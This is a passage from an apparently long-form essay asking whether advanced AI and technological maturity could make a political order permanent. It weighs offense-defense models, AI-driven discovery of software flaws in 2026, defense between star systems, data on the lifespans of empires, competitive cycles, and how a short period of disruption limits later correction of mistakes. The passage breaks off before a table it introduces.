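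Weaker powers could delay this by joining forces against whoever was ahead, as European states did against Napoleon. But they would have to keep succeeding, since one complete victory would end the contest. The world would stay open while the fighting continued, but this would be a poor kind of openness.

The powers might instead agree to enforce peace jointly. Assadi discusses a proposal for "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to carry out an agreement. But each side might secretly sabotage the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a real warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling fake weapons.

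Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because, if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may be unable to understand or rewrite themselves much better than we can understand our own brains. If joint enforcement did work, its terms would determine how much openness survived. Governments could still change in other ways under a pact that banned only invasion, but not if the pact also protected every ruler from revolt.

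### When neither has a clear advantage

States may fare worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because small forces are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be quick, with relatively small losses. States do worst in between, where they need to arm heavily to deter an attack.

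The risk of war also depends on the number of powers. Ten powers make 45 pairs that could fight, and 100 powers make 4,950. If each pair had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going to war in a given year, ten powers would have a war about once every 2,200 years, and 100 powers about once every 20 years. Powers with no near neighbours would face less danger.

Deterrence might prevent most of these wars. Karnofsky suggests that attacks could remain possible but be so risky and damaging to the attacker that the major powers choose not to make them. This works only if the victim knows who attacked and can still strike back. Nuclear deterrence has lasted for less than a century and has nearly failed several times, so it is weak evidence about whether deterrence could last for a million years.

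Openness would probably last longest under a mixed balance between attack and defence, because powers could still fall but no one could easily defeat them all. Those conditions would also prolong the risk of a war that destroyed everyone.

### How the balance changes as forces grow

A ratio of attacking to defending forces that is enough for victory when both sides are small may not be enough when both are large. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that, in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

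Their simplest example is an invasion. A defender guards a border with ten possible points of attack and spreads its soldiers evenly because it does not know where the attack will come. The attacker can concentrate its soldiers, but only up to a limit, because crowded soldiers get in each other's way. Suppose at most 10,000 soldiers can fight at one point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it must defeat there.

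Suppose the defender spreads its soldiers evenly across ten points, each defender can stop two attackers, and at most 10,000 attackers fit at one point. If each side has 10,000 soldiers, the attacker sends them all to one point, meets 1,000 defenders, and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 on each side, it attacks two points and gets 12,000 through. With 40,000 it gets 8,000 through, and with 50,000 it gets none, because the 5,000 defenders at each point can stop the largest force that fits there. Even an attacker with a million soldiers could not break through then, so a small country with that many defenders at every point would be safe from a much larger one.

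Their second example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender make enough effort to find *A* and *D* of them at random, the expected number of zero-days is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*.

The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

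| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker to find alone. The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

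The same pattern should appear wherever a defender can cover every point of attack and will win at any point it covers fully. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires one at each missile, about one missile in ten gets through, so an attack with 1,000 missiles would score about 100 hits. To keep expected hits at one, the defender would need three interceptors per missile against 1,000 missiles, and six per missile against a million. A solid wall of interceptors might stop everything, but the interceptors would collide with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance of filling the space around a target, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. They call this plausible but far from certain.

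The end of invention would fix how any two given forces perform against each other, but the advantage could still shift between attack and defence, because both sides' forces could keep growing as their economies expanded. Powers might reach technological maturity when attack is easy and find, after a century of building drones, that nobody can attack successfully. Or they might keep adding missiles, which would make defence steadily harder.

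### The surge in software flaws in 2026

AI has recently put the zero-day model to a partial test, because searching for flaws now takes much less effort. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing.

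The share of flaws that attackers exploit fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck. The Next Web reports that the number of flaws known to be exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) looked separately at 1,061 flaws that finders had credited to AI and confirmed attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3%. A VulnCheck researcher quoted in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) concludes that AI is so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

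But the number of flaws attackers use can rise even as the share falls, if the total grows fast enough. If attackers used 1.9% of 50,000 flaws one year and 1.4% of 100,000 the next, the number they used would rise from 950 to 1,400. According to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026), Google reports that exploitation has grown by almost 100%. Google and VulnCheck may disagree less than their headlines suggest, since Google emphasizes the number and VulnCheck emphasizes the share.

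Public records also miss the flaws that matter most in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. An attacker who finds a useful zero-day keeps it secret, so it enters the count only after somebody else discovers it or notices an attack. The low share of published flaws that attackers exploit is reassuring about those flaws, but it is weak evidence about secret ones.

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but VulnCheck says only 126 had led to published entries by the middle of the year. By November 9 the number was 442. Some of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, and others are probably waiting for programmers, often volunteers, to check and fix them. The model leaves out this delay because it treats a flaw as harmless as soon as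 the defender finds it.

We can also tell that defenders are not close to finding everything, because the yearly count more than doubled. If little were left to find, the count would have fallen even as they searched harder. The world could be anywhere in the upper rows of the table, where more searching by both sides still helps attackers.

### Whether software flaws are a fair model of invention

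Like a flaw, a disruptive invention is most dangerous to an established power while only a rival knows about it. If both sides search a finite stock harder, such surprises should become more common at first and then rarer as less remains to find. This fits the prediction that AI would bring a short, turbulent period followed by a quieter one.

The comparison with zero-day flaws no longer holds once both sides have made the same discovery. A programmer who learns of a flaw can remove it, but a government that learns how to build a hydrogen bomb can't remove the other side's bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, and neither could defend itself against them. The zero-day model therefore helps explain how surprise might end, but it can't be used to predict whether attack or defence would have the advantage afterwards, because it assumes that shared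 knowledge favours the defender.

Software also differs from the laws of physics because people keep adding new flaws to it. Suppose that programmers introduce 100 flaws a year. If each takes two weeks to find and repair, about four will be open at any time, and if each takes three months, 25 will be. A mature civilization might do better by writing a program once, proving mathematically that it meets its specification, and then leaving it alone, although the proof would not help if the specification itself was wrong.

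### Why star systems might be easy to defend

If civilization spreads through space, the balance between attack and defence could matter more between star systems than on Earth. MacAskill thinks that settled star systems might be strongly defence-dominant, in which case their first owners could keep them forever. Several physical considerations make this plausible.

The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away, so an attacker would have to send everything it needed on a journey of years or centuries, while the defender would already have a whole star's energy and several planets' worth of material. An attacker ten light-years away would also see the defences as they were ten years earlier, and its ships would take more than another ten years to arrive.

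The defender would also have some warning. Light from the launch travels faster than the ships, so if they set out from *d* light-years away at a fraction *β* of the speed of light, the defender sees the launch *d*(1/*β* − 1) years before they arrive. The attacker can shorten the warning by going faster, but each kilogram then takes more energy to accelerate. The table gives the warning time and the energy per kilogram for an attack from ten light-years away.

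| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning | Energy per kilogram (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 years | 0.1 |
| 50% | 10 years | 3.3 |
| 90% | 13 months | 28 |
| 99% | 37 days | 131 |
| 99.9% | 4 days | 459 |

Speed would also endanger the attacker. If a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light hit a gram of dust, the collision would release as much energy as a 130-kiloton bomb. A defender who knew the ship's path might only need to scatter gravel across it. An attacker who wanted to occupy the system would have to slow down first, which takes more energy and gives the defender more time.

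### Weapons that distance might not stop

These reasons apply much more strongly to an invader than to an attacker who only wants to destroy. A projectile meant to destroy a planet would not have to slow down, and the planet could not move out of its way. At 99% of the speed of light, a 1,000-tonne projectile would hit with roughly the energy of the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs.

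A mature civilization could also easily supply the energy, which the sun gives off in less than two thousandths of a second. MacAskill himself estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies we could reach beyond it. If settlement takes so little energy, so does bombardment. Energy requirements would protect a star system only if an attack took much more energy than the defence against it, and nobody knows whether it would.

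A beam of light would give no warning, because the light from the firing would arrive with the beam. In principle, a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide could focus an infrared laser on a spot about 230 kilometres across at a distance of ten light-years. The attacker would see the target as it was ten years earlier, and the beam would take another ten years to arrive, so the attacker would have to predict 20 years of the target's motion. That is possible for a planet, which follows a predictable orbit, but not for a small habitat that changes course at random. People who feared such weapons could live in many scattered habitats, though they would have to give up living on planets.

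Distance does not protect against hostile information either. In MacAskill's description, the first probes to arrive would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Anyone who could forge those instructions could capture a settlement without sending a ship. Slow, hard-to-detect probes might also enter the outskirts of a star system and build an army there from asteroids.

The hardest weapon to stop would be one that changed space itself. According to some theories of particle physics, empty space may not be in its most stable state. If something pushed a small region into a more stable state, the change would spread outward at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows how to trigger this, or whether anyone could. If it were possible and took few resources, every settlement could destroy itself and all the others within reach, so the only protection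 would be to stop anyone from ever trying it.

Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another. Under known physics, nothing could then travel between the groups, which would give each a nearly perfect defence against the others, but the star systems within a group could still fight. Assadi considers it unclear whether the ultimate balance of technology favours defence, which seems right. A star system would probably be hard to take and hold, but its inhabitants might still be easy to kill. Early shares could persist under those conditions, though deterrence would have to provide much of the protection that MacAskill attributes to defence.

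### Whether the full set of technologies is safe

A more hopeful argument is that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, because each dangerous invention has an antidote, but that discovering technologies in the wrong order could be dangerous. Bostrom may be right that some invention would by default destroy the civilization that made it, but only if it came before its antidote. An engineered virus, for example, would be far less dangerous in a world that already had cheap air filters and could make a new vaccine within days. A machine that let a small group alter a planet's atmosphere would threaten civilization less if people already lived on many planets.

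If the argument is right, faster research can reduce the danger by shortening the wait for the antidote. Suppose a dangerous invention carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until its antidote is in use. At the old pace, the antidote would take 50 years to discover and another ten to put into use, and the total risk over those 60 years would be about 45%. If research ran ten times faster but putting the antidote into use still took ten years, the wait would be 15 years and the total risk about 14%. However, faster research would also bring other dangerous inventions sooner, and several might arrive before people had dealt with the first.

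A single dangerous technology with no antidote would refute the claim that every dangerous technology has one. The clearest example would be a way to destabilize empty space. An antidote that costs far more than the weapon would weaken the claim nearly as much, since people might never be able to afford enough of it. So would an antidote that works only if everybody adopts it. Even if each dangerous technology is very likely to have an affordable antidote, they may not all have one. If there are 20 such technologies, and each independently has a 95% chance of having an affordable antidote, the chance that all 20 do is only about 36%.

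Each danger needs a defence that works against it, and a vaccine does not stop a missile. People who expect mature technology to favour defence sometimes point out that helpful inventions have so far greatly outnumbered destructive ones, but this does not show that every danger has a defence. Nor can we infer it from the assumption that a mature civilization would be stable, because that stability is in dispute. The best evidence would be a general reason why protecting something should take fewer resources than destroying it, but for most physical objects the opposite seems to be true.

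Some defences would also be bad for openness. If the only protection against some cheap weapon were the constant surveillance that Bostrom describes, a mature civilization would be safe only while somebody kept watching, and the watchers would be very hard to remove.

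## What could still change once technology stops changing

Invention was slow for most of recorded history, but states still fell, as Egypt's dynasties did. The end of invention might therefore do little to make future states more stable.

### How long pre-modern states lasted

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman took the dates of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 from older surveys by Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reproduces the data, in which lifespans range from 30 years to 1,000 years for Elam, in what is now Iran. The lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, which arises when the risk of ending is the same every year, regardless of an empire's age. An average of 220 years implies a yearly risk of about 0.45%. At that rate, 63% of empires survive any given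 century, and about 1% last a thousand years.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years, half lasted at least 210, and the exponential pattern fitted again. Ciliberti found no statistically significant departure from it, but the test was lenient because the same data had been used to set the curve's average. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they collapsed, so shrinking borders gave no warning.

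Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead, in *The vulnerability of aging states*, that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They applied survival analysis, a method from medicine, to 324 pre-modern states, measuring what share of those that reached a given age ended soon afterward. A person's risk of dying rises much faster, doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second database, which covers 291 societies.

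Whether states really age is unsettled. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds a constant rate of loss in data collected by Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors. Scheffer's result may also have been influenced by how the sample was chosen. To be included, a state had to have institutions that could work without its ruler's charisma (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). This rule leaves out conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died, so it may make young states look safer than they were. Either way, most pre-modern states were gone within about three centuries.

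Individual reigns were much shorter. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, find that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate from 221 BC to AD 1911, and that half ended within ten years. China invented printing and gunpowder in that period, so even major inventions seem to have had little effect on how long emperors ruled.

The lifespans of states are only a rough guide to how much changed. Many of the endings in Kemp's dataset are changes of dynasty, in which a new family might take over much the same bureaucracy. Kemp gives Rome's change from a republic to an empire as an example of an ending, but in Ciliberti's data Rome lasts just over a thousand years. During those years emperors replaced the republic, nearly all free inhabitants became citizens, and Christianity replaced the old state religion. A count of fallen states can miss changes like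 these, which a permanent order might also have to prevent.

### What the usual reply assumes

The usual reply is that these states fell because of disputed successions, invasions, famines and weak control over distant provinces, all of which advanced technology might prevent. This is reasonable, but it depends on a premise separate from technological maturity, which is that people with enough power could remove the other causes of change. A civilization with every possible technology might still contain a thousand rival states, some of whose rulers chose to age and die, and could see as many invasions and disputed successions as ancient Mesopotamia. A dominant power might also remove most of these causes long before invention ended. The end of invention would guarantee only that no new device could bring an old cause back.

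*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives some idea of which causes of state collapse would matter most. In this computer model of the Old World, rivals annex 70% of states. The other 30% fall to internal crises, which occur when a growing population produces more people seeking elite positions than there are positions to fill. The largest empires all fall this way, because hardly any rival is big enough to conquer them. A world government would have no rivals, so its survival would depend on its internal politics.

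Removing most of the risk would not be enough for a state to last a million years. Suppose a state starts with a 0.45% chance of ending each year, the rate from Arbesman's data, and 70% of that risk disappears because nobody can invade. The state would then last about 730 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the original risk more than 6,000-fold.

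Stopping ageing might also prolong rulers' time in power less than people expect. Chinese emperors' risk of losing the throne did not rise the longer they held it, which suggests that old age did not end most of their reigns. Sandberg similarly estimates that the average dictator would gain only four years in power from not ageing.

It may even be a mistake to consider the causes one at a time. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time their population fell and violence rose, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. If a society this fragile is protected from drought, it may simply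 collapse for another reason. But a government that knew how to keep its society resilient would not need to prevent every shock.

### What can vary when hardware is fixed

*What might we infer about optimized futures?* lists four things that could still vary once hardware can no longer improve: how much of space a civilization occupies, what information it has, which algorithms it runs, and what goals and values it pursues. Magnus Vinding compares this to a world in which everybody has the same final model of phone but runs different software on it. Vinding also points out that civilizations might differ greatly without ever changing, or might all keep changing but go through the same stages.

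Expansion into space would change the balance of power quickly at first and then hardly at all. If a civilization spreads in every direction at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years it is growing by a fraction 3/*t* a year, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. If two civilizations expand at the same speed without getting in each other's way, but one starts 100 years earlier, the first will be eight times as large as the second 200 years after it starts. It will be 37% larger after a thousand years and about 0.03% larger after a million.

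Information could still change who wins, because facts about an opponent go out of date. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the US Navy had three aircraft carriers and the Japanese striking force had four, but the Americans won, largely because codebreakers had told them where the Japanese would attack. Powers with identical weapons would have even more reason to seek such advantages. They would also have to choose what to remember, since even a perfect probe would have limited memory.

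Vinding allows that algorithms might stop varying much if a few turn out to be best for nearly every purpose. Goals and values probably have more room to vary. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with better technology, so civilizations with very different goals have reason to develop the same devices. Vinding sees no equally strong pressure toward one set of values or institutions, and observes that computing power has clearly risen in recent decades while values have moved in no obvious direction. But a few decades is too short to show much, since farming took thousands of years to make societies more hierarchical.

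Values could change without any new technology. Competition could reward some values over others, people could reconsider theirs, or values could drift. Factions could also split, and people could move to places whose laws they preferred.

### Whether institutions and ideas count as technology

Vinding expects algorithms to vary after technology has stopped improving, but Bostrom counts algorithms as technology. His definition covers all "instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information", and his examples include double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings.

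New methods of organization can be disruptive. In 1793 revolutionary France, which was at war with most of its neighbours, began to conscript unmarried young men on a huge scale. Their weapons were much like their enemies', but within about a year France had roughly 750,000 men under arms, and it went on to conquer much of western Europe.

If methods like mass conscription count as technology, a civilization is not mature until it has found nearly all the useful methods of this kind. That could take far longer than perfecting its engines. A constitution with 100 yes-or-no provisions could have about 10³⁰ forms. An engineer may be able to test a new alloy in a week, but nobody can be sure that a constitution will survive disputed successions until it has been through a few. Simulated societies might speed up the testing if they behaved enough like real ones.

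If new methods of organization do not count as technology, maturity comes sooner but rules out less disruption, because somebody could still invent a method as disruptive as mass conscription afterward. Nobody can consistently use this narrow definition to argue that maturity is close and a broader one, which includes such methods, to argue that nothing disruptive would remain to be invented.

Strategies are even harder to exhaust, because how well a strategy works depends on what opponents expect. A surprise attack that failed a hundred years ago may succeed once everyone has stopped preparing for it. A mature civilization could have a complete list of strategies and still not know which would work next year.

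Philosophical ideas fit Bostrom's definition worst. The argument that slavery is wrong changed what some people wanted, rather than giving them a better way to get what they already wanted. Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, after decades of campaigning and several revolts by enslaved people. Historians disagree about how much economic interests contributed, but the campaigners' case did not depend on a new technology. People in a mature civilization might still come across a new moral argument, but it would change how they were governed only if those in power were willing to listen to it or could not ignore the people it had persuaded.

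### Decay and competition among immortals

Robin Hanson's doubts about permanent values, set out on Overcoming Bias, also apply at technological maturity. Firms, cities, nations and software can outlast people but still change or decay. Immortals can still compete, as bacteria do all the time, and until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal. A commenter on his post says that firms also show signs of ageing, as their founders leave and they lose the secrets that made them successful.

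The main reply to the point about decay is that errors can be corrected. Karnofsky imagines virtual societies that keep several copies of everything important and reset themselves if any of it changes. Computers can already do this very well for stored data. In ordinary computer memory, roughly one bit in 70 billion flips each day, so a file of 10¹⁵ bits would pick up about 15,000 errors a day. Suppose a computer keeps three copies and corrects every bit once a day by majority vote. If the errors are independent, one will get through about every 4,000 years, or about every 80 trillion years if the computer keeps five copies.

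Error correction does not help when a program fails because the computers around it have changed. If invention ended, a program that worked on the final kind of computer could keep working. Firms would benefit too, because many decline when a new product replaces theirs. Hanson's examples of software and firms come from a time of rapid technological change, so they probably exaggerate how much an institution would decay at technological maturity. His point about cities and nations is stronger, because their values changed even in centuries when technology changed slowly.

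Error correction also requires somebody to decide which changes are errors. A society that reset itself whenever anything changed could not learn. If a society protected only a short list of features, everything else could drift, and people might eventually interpret the list differently.

Central control is the usual reply to the point about competition, since a society without rivals does not have to keep up with them. But a declining world government would have no competitors to take over from it, the way other firms take over a declining firm's customers. It might survive in poor condition for a very long time, or collapse with nothing ready to replace it.

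### Competition with a predictable result

If nobody gains central control, competition might continue for as long as civilization does, but the future could still be settled in the ways that matter most. Karnofsky calls this "predictable competitive dynamics", the second of his three kinds of long-run future. The beings that filled the galaxy might do little except compete for resources. An observer could not predict who would win a particular war, but could predict roughly what kind of beings would be alive in a million years, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule.

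Even a small reproductive advantage would eventually spread a trait through almost the whole population if conditions stayed the same. Suppose one in a million digital minds has a trait that makes those with it multiply 1% faster each year than everyone else. After about 1,400 years, half of all minds would have the trait, and after another 900 or so, all but one in 10,000 would. New technology might make the trait useless long before then, but that couldn't happen if invention had ended.

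Assadi suggests that traits such as better concentration, more joy in work and more fear of doing it badly might spread among digital minds in this way. Wealth per person also could not keep growing if resources were fixed. Population growth might then reduce people to subsistence, leaving them little to spend on anything that did not help them compete. Assadi adds that even if competition eventually ended, its effects could last, because it would already have shaped the values of whoever ended it.

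Karnofsky's conclusion depends on one kind of competitor being best nearly everywhere. If several ways of life did about equally well, they might coexist. If the best way to compete depended on what everyone else was doing, there might be no final winner.

### Cycles without new ideas

The leading kind of army could keep changing even after technology stops changing. Suppose pikemen stop cavalry, archers defeat pikemen, and cavalry ride down archers. When most armies rely on cavalry, a ruler does well to train pikemen. Once pikemen are common, archers become the better choice, and then cavalry again. Biologists have found a cycle like this among side-blotched lizards in California, whose males use three mating strategies. Each strategy does well against one of the others and badly against the third, and the most common strategy changes every few years.

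In a simple model, whether the cycle lasts depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Each type's share of the population grows when it does better than average. Meeting the type it beats adds *w* to its success, and meeting the type it loses to subtracts *l*. If *w* is greater than *l*, the swings shrink until all three types are equally common. If the two are equal, the cycle goes on forever. If *l* is greater, the swings grow until one type becomes so rare that chance can wipe it out. The cycle then ends, because one of the two remaining types always beats the other and takes over permanently.

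A large power could avoid the problem by keeping equal numbers of pikemen, archers and cavalry, since no single type beats that mixture on average. Cycles are therefore more likely to last where competitors have to commit to one approach, as with trade policy, since a country can't both ban foreign trade and depend on it.

Politics inside a single state can also cycle. Suppose three equally large groups of voters are choosing among three constitutions, A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever constitution is in force, a majority would like to replace it with another, even if no voter ever has a new idea or changes their mind.

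Even without such cycles, a closed society with finitely many possible states would eventually have to settle or repeat itself, as Bostrom points out. (If chance plays a part, it may repeat its states in an irregular order.) How soon this would happen depends on how much detail we count. A society described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. If it changed once a day, it could go more than 10²⁷ years without a repeat, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. But if we count just ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there are elections and whether people can own land, there are only 1,024 combinations. A society that adopted a new one every century would have tried them all in about 100,000 years. Its rulers and laws might keep changing after that, but any combination of those ten features would be one it had already tried.

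A civilization could also collapse and lose its technology, and it would then have inventions to rediscover. Bostrom doubts that this cycle of collapse and recovery could repeat indefinitely. Whatever caused the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization but never so strong that it killed everyone. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in either extinction or a lasting recovery, the chance that the cycles were still going after 20 collapses would be only 12%.

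### Dwindling resources and alien civilizations

No order can outlast its energy supply. The smallest stars will shine for trillions of years, and a civilization could store fuel to use after that, but the amount within its reach is finite. An order that lasted until the fuel ran out would be permanent for practical purposes, but scarcity could cause trouble well before then. Powers that had agreed on how to share a growing supply might break the agreement once each had to decide what to shut down. They would have plenty of warning, because astronomers can already estimate how long a star will last.

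Alien civilizations would be harder to plan for. Hanson expects even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time to meet rapidly expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so he concludes that no order on Earth could last forever. His estimate comes from a model of how such civilizations would spread, and astronomers have not seen any sign of one. A billion years is more than four million times as long as the average empire in Arbesman's data lasted, so this limit is too distant to help people living under a bad government.

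If two mature civilizations met, both would have reached the same physical limits, unlike most distant peoples who met in the past. Vinding suggests that an older civilization might therefore watch a younger one closely and halt its development before it caught up. The older civilization would especially want to know about the younger one's values and institutions, which physics does not determine. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problems of competition and coordination would return each time civilizations from different planets met. An order that had removed every internal cause of change would then depend on how its resources and defences compared with the other civilization's.

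## What a short period of disruption means for correcting mistakes

Many people who care about the far future put preventing human extinction first. One of their reasons is that later generations can correct mistakes only if humanity survives. The strength of this reason depends on how long those generations will have to make corrections. History suggests they will have plenty of time, since no social order has lasted indefinitely. But if AI shortens the period of disruptive novelty to a few decades, a bad order that survives them might never face another serious threat.

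### The option value argument

An option is the right to make a choice later, and it is worth having if you expect to learn something first. Bostrom argues that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly", in a passage that Rozendal (2019) examines closely in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*. Later generations will probably know more than we do, but they can use that knowledge only if humanity survives. They could improve a disappointing future, or decide against settling space if they concluded that it would spread suffering. MacAskill suggested in 2014 that they could even let humanity die out.

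Rozendal doubts that this option is worth much. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of the thesis also published separately, compares civilization to an asset. Keeping an asset has high option value if you don't know whether you will need it, couldn't get it back if you lost it, and will be able to act on what you learn. Humanity's survival clearly meets the first two conditions. The third requires future people to be able and motivated to change course. Under a dictatorship, the subjects may want to change course when only the dictator can.

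In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine the narrower option of not settling space. To make a better decision than we could, future people would need better values, a better understanding of the consequences, or more willingness and ability to act on their morals. To hold back from space, they would have to reach a fairly high standard in all of these and also coordinate, because a single group could start settlement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of this option at only 0.07, using a rough model in which the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

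They also point out that the option to correct mistakes later tends to exist where people need it least. Suppose that careful, well-meaning people control half of all possible futures, and 10% of those would go badly without correction. Careless or cruel people control the other half, and 60% of those would go badly. Only the first group corrects its mistakes. Without correction, 35% of all futures would go badly, and later correction prevents only a seventh of those.

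*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* applies the same reasoning to futures with extreme suffering, and a commenter adds that survival also leaves open the possibility of losing control. But the critics quoted in the piece don't dismiss option value entirely. One concedes that our descendants may discover something that changes how everyone thinks about these risks.

These critics mostly ask who will hold power when the time comes to choose. The end of disruptive invention adds a problem of timing. If people needed 200 years to work out what was wrong with their society, and someone made their own power permanent after 30, the answer would come 170 years too late. It could still help if those in power were willing to listen, but nobody could force them to.

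### Twenty upheavals or a hundred years

How much a short period matters depends on what makes correction happen. Suppose a bad order would face 20 upheavals over the next century at the old pace of invention, and AI squeezes the same 20 into a decade. If each upheaval gives people a 10% chance of correcting the order, the speed makes no difference. But if correction takes time, and people have a 1% chance of achieving it each year, their overall chance falls from about 63% over the century to about 10% over the decade.

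| What correction depends on | Over a century | Over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Upheavals (20 in all, with a 10% chance each) | 88% | 88% |
| Calendar time (1% a year) | 63% | 10% |

The 88% is probably too high even if upheavals are what matters, because it treats every bad order as equally fragile. If half of them have a 20% chance of falling in each upheaval and the other half can't fall at all, the average chance in the first upheaval is still 10%, but only 49% will have fallen after 20 upheavals. Nearly all the remaining orders are ones that can't fall, so further upheavals would make little difference.

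Reforms often need both an upheaval and long preparation. In 1866 John Stuart Mill presented Parliament with a petition from about 1,500 women asking for the vote. Some British women got it in 1918, at the end of the First World War, and in 1928 women got it on the same terms as men. Historians disagree about how much the war contributed. But a similar war in 1870 would probably not have had the same result, because the campaigners had not yet persuaded enough people.

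If the chance of correction at each upheaval is proportional to the time since the last one, it falls from 10% when upheavals are five years apart to 1% when they are six months apart. Twenty upheavals in a decade then give an 18% chance of correction. This is closer to the calendar-time result, even though upheavals still bring down the old order.

### Whether AI could speed up correction

AI might help people think faster as well as invent faster. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that AI could help people reflect on their values or come up with new ethical arguments itself. If AI made every part of correction ten times faster, a decade would allow as much correction as a century would otherwise. But it will probably speed up some parts more than others. The table assumes the same 1% yearly chance as before and shows how the result for a decade depends on how much of the work AI speeds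 up.

| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | Chance of correction within a decade |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 17% |
| Nine-tenths | 41% |
| All | 63% |

Finding a loophole in a treaty or drafting a better law is mostly thinking, so AI could make it much faster. But people may have to live under a policy for years before they know whether they like it, and an opposition party may have to wait for an election. Moral change could be slower still. MacAskill's essay for Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress also needs new generations, a decade is too short for it even with very capable AI.

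Technology could even remove this source of progress. MacAskill expects that most new minds will be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and that parents may eventually choose their children's preferences too. Each generation could then pass on its mistakes unchanged. Adults might also learn to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of a doctrine forever, and ordinary people might face social pressure to make their disgust at some unpopular opinion permanent.

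Much would also depend on who designs the AI that people consult. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill says a handful of companies currently decide how AI advisers use their discretion. He would like AI to encourage reflection without promoting a particular moral view. Even then, if most of the world took advice from a few similar models, people might make the same mistake at once and have nobody left to point it out.

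Calendar time therefore seems to be the better guide to whether moral mistakes get fixed, because people have to notice and argue about them first. The number of upheavals may be a better guide to whether a ruler falls, since a rival with a new weapon doesn't need to wait for public opinion to change.

### Upheaval can undo improvements too

Upheaval helped Germany gain a better political order and later helped destroy it. Germany became a republic in November 1918, as it was losing the First World War, and women gained the vote within weeks. The Depression began 11 years later and helped Hitler reach power in 1933.

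The 88% in the earlier example leaves out this second possibility. Suppose each upheaval has a 10% chance of turning a bad order into a good one, and some chance of doing the reverse. The table shows the chance of having a good order after 20 upheavals.

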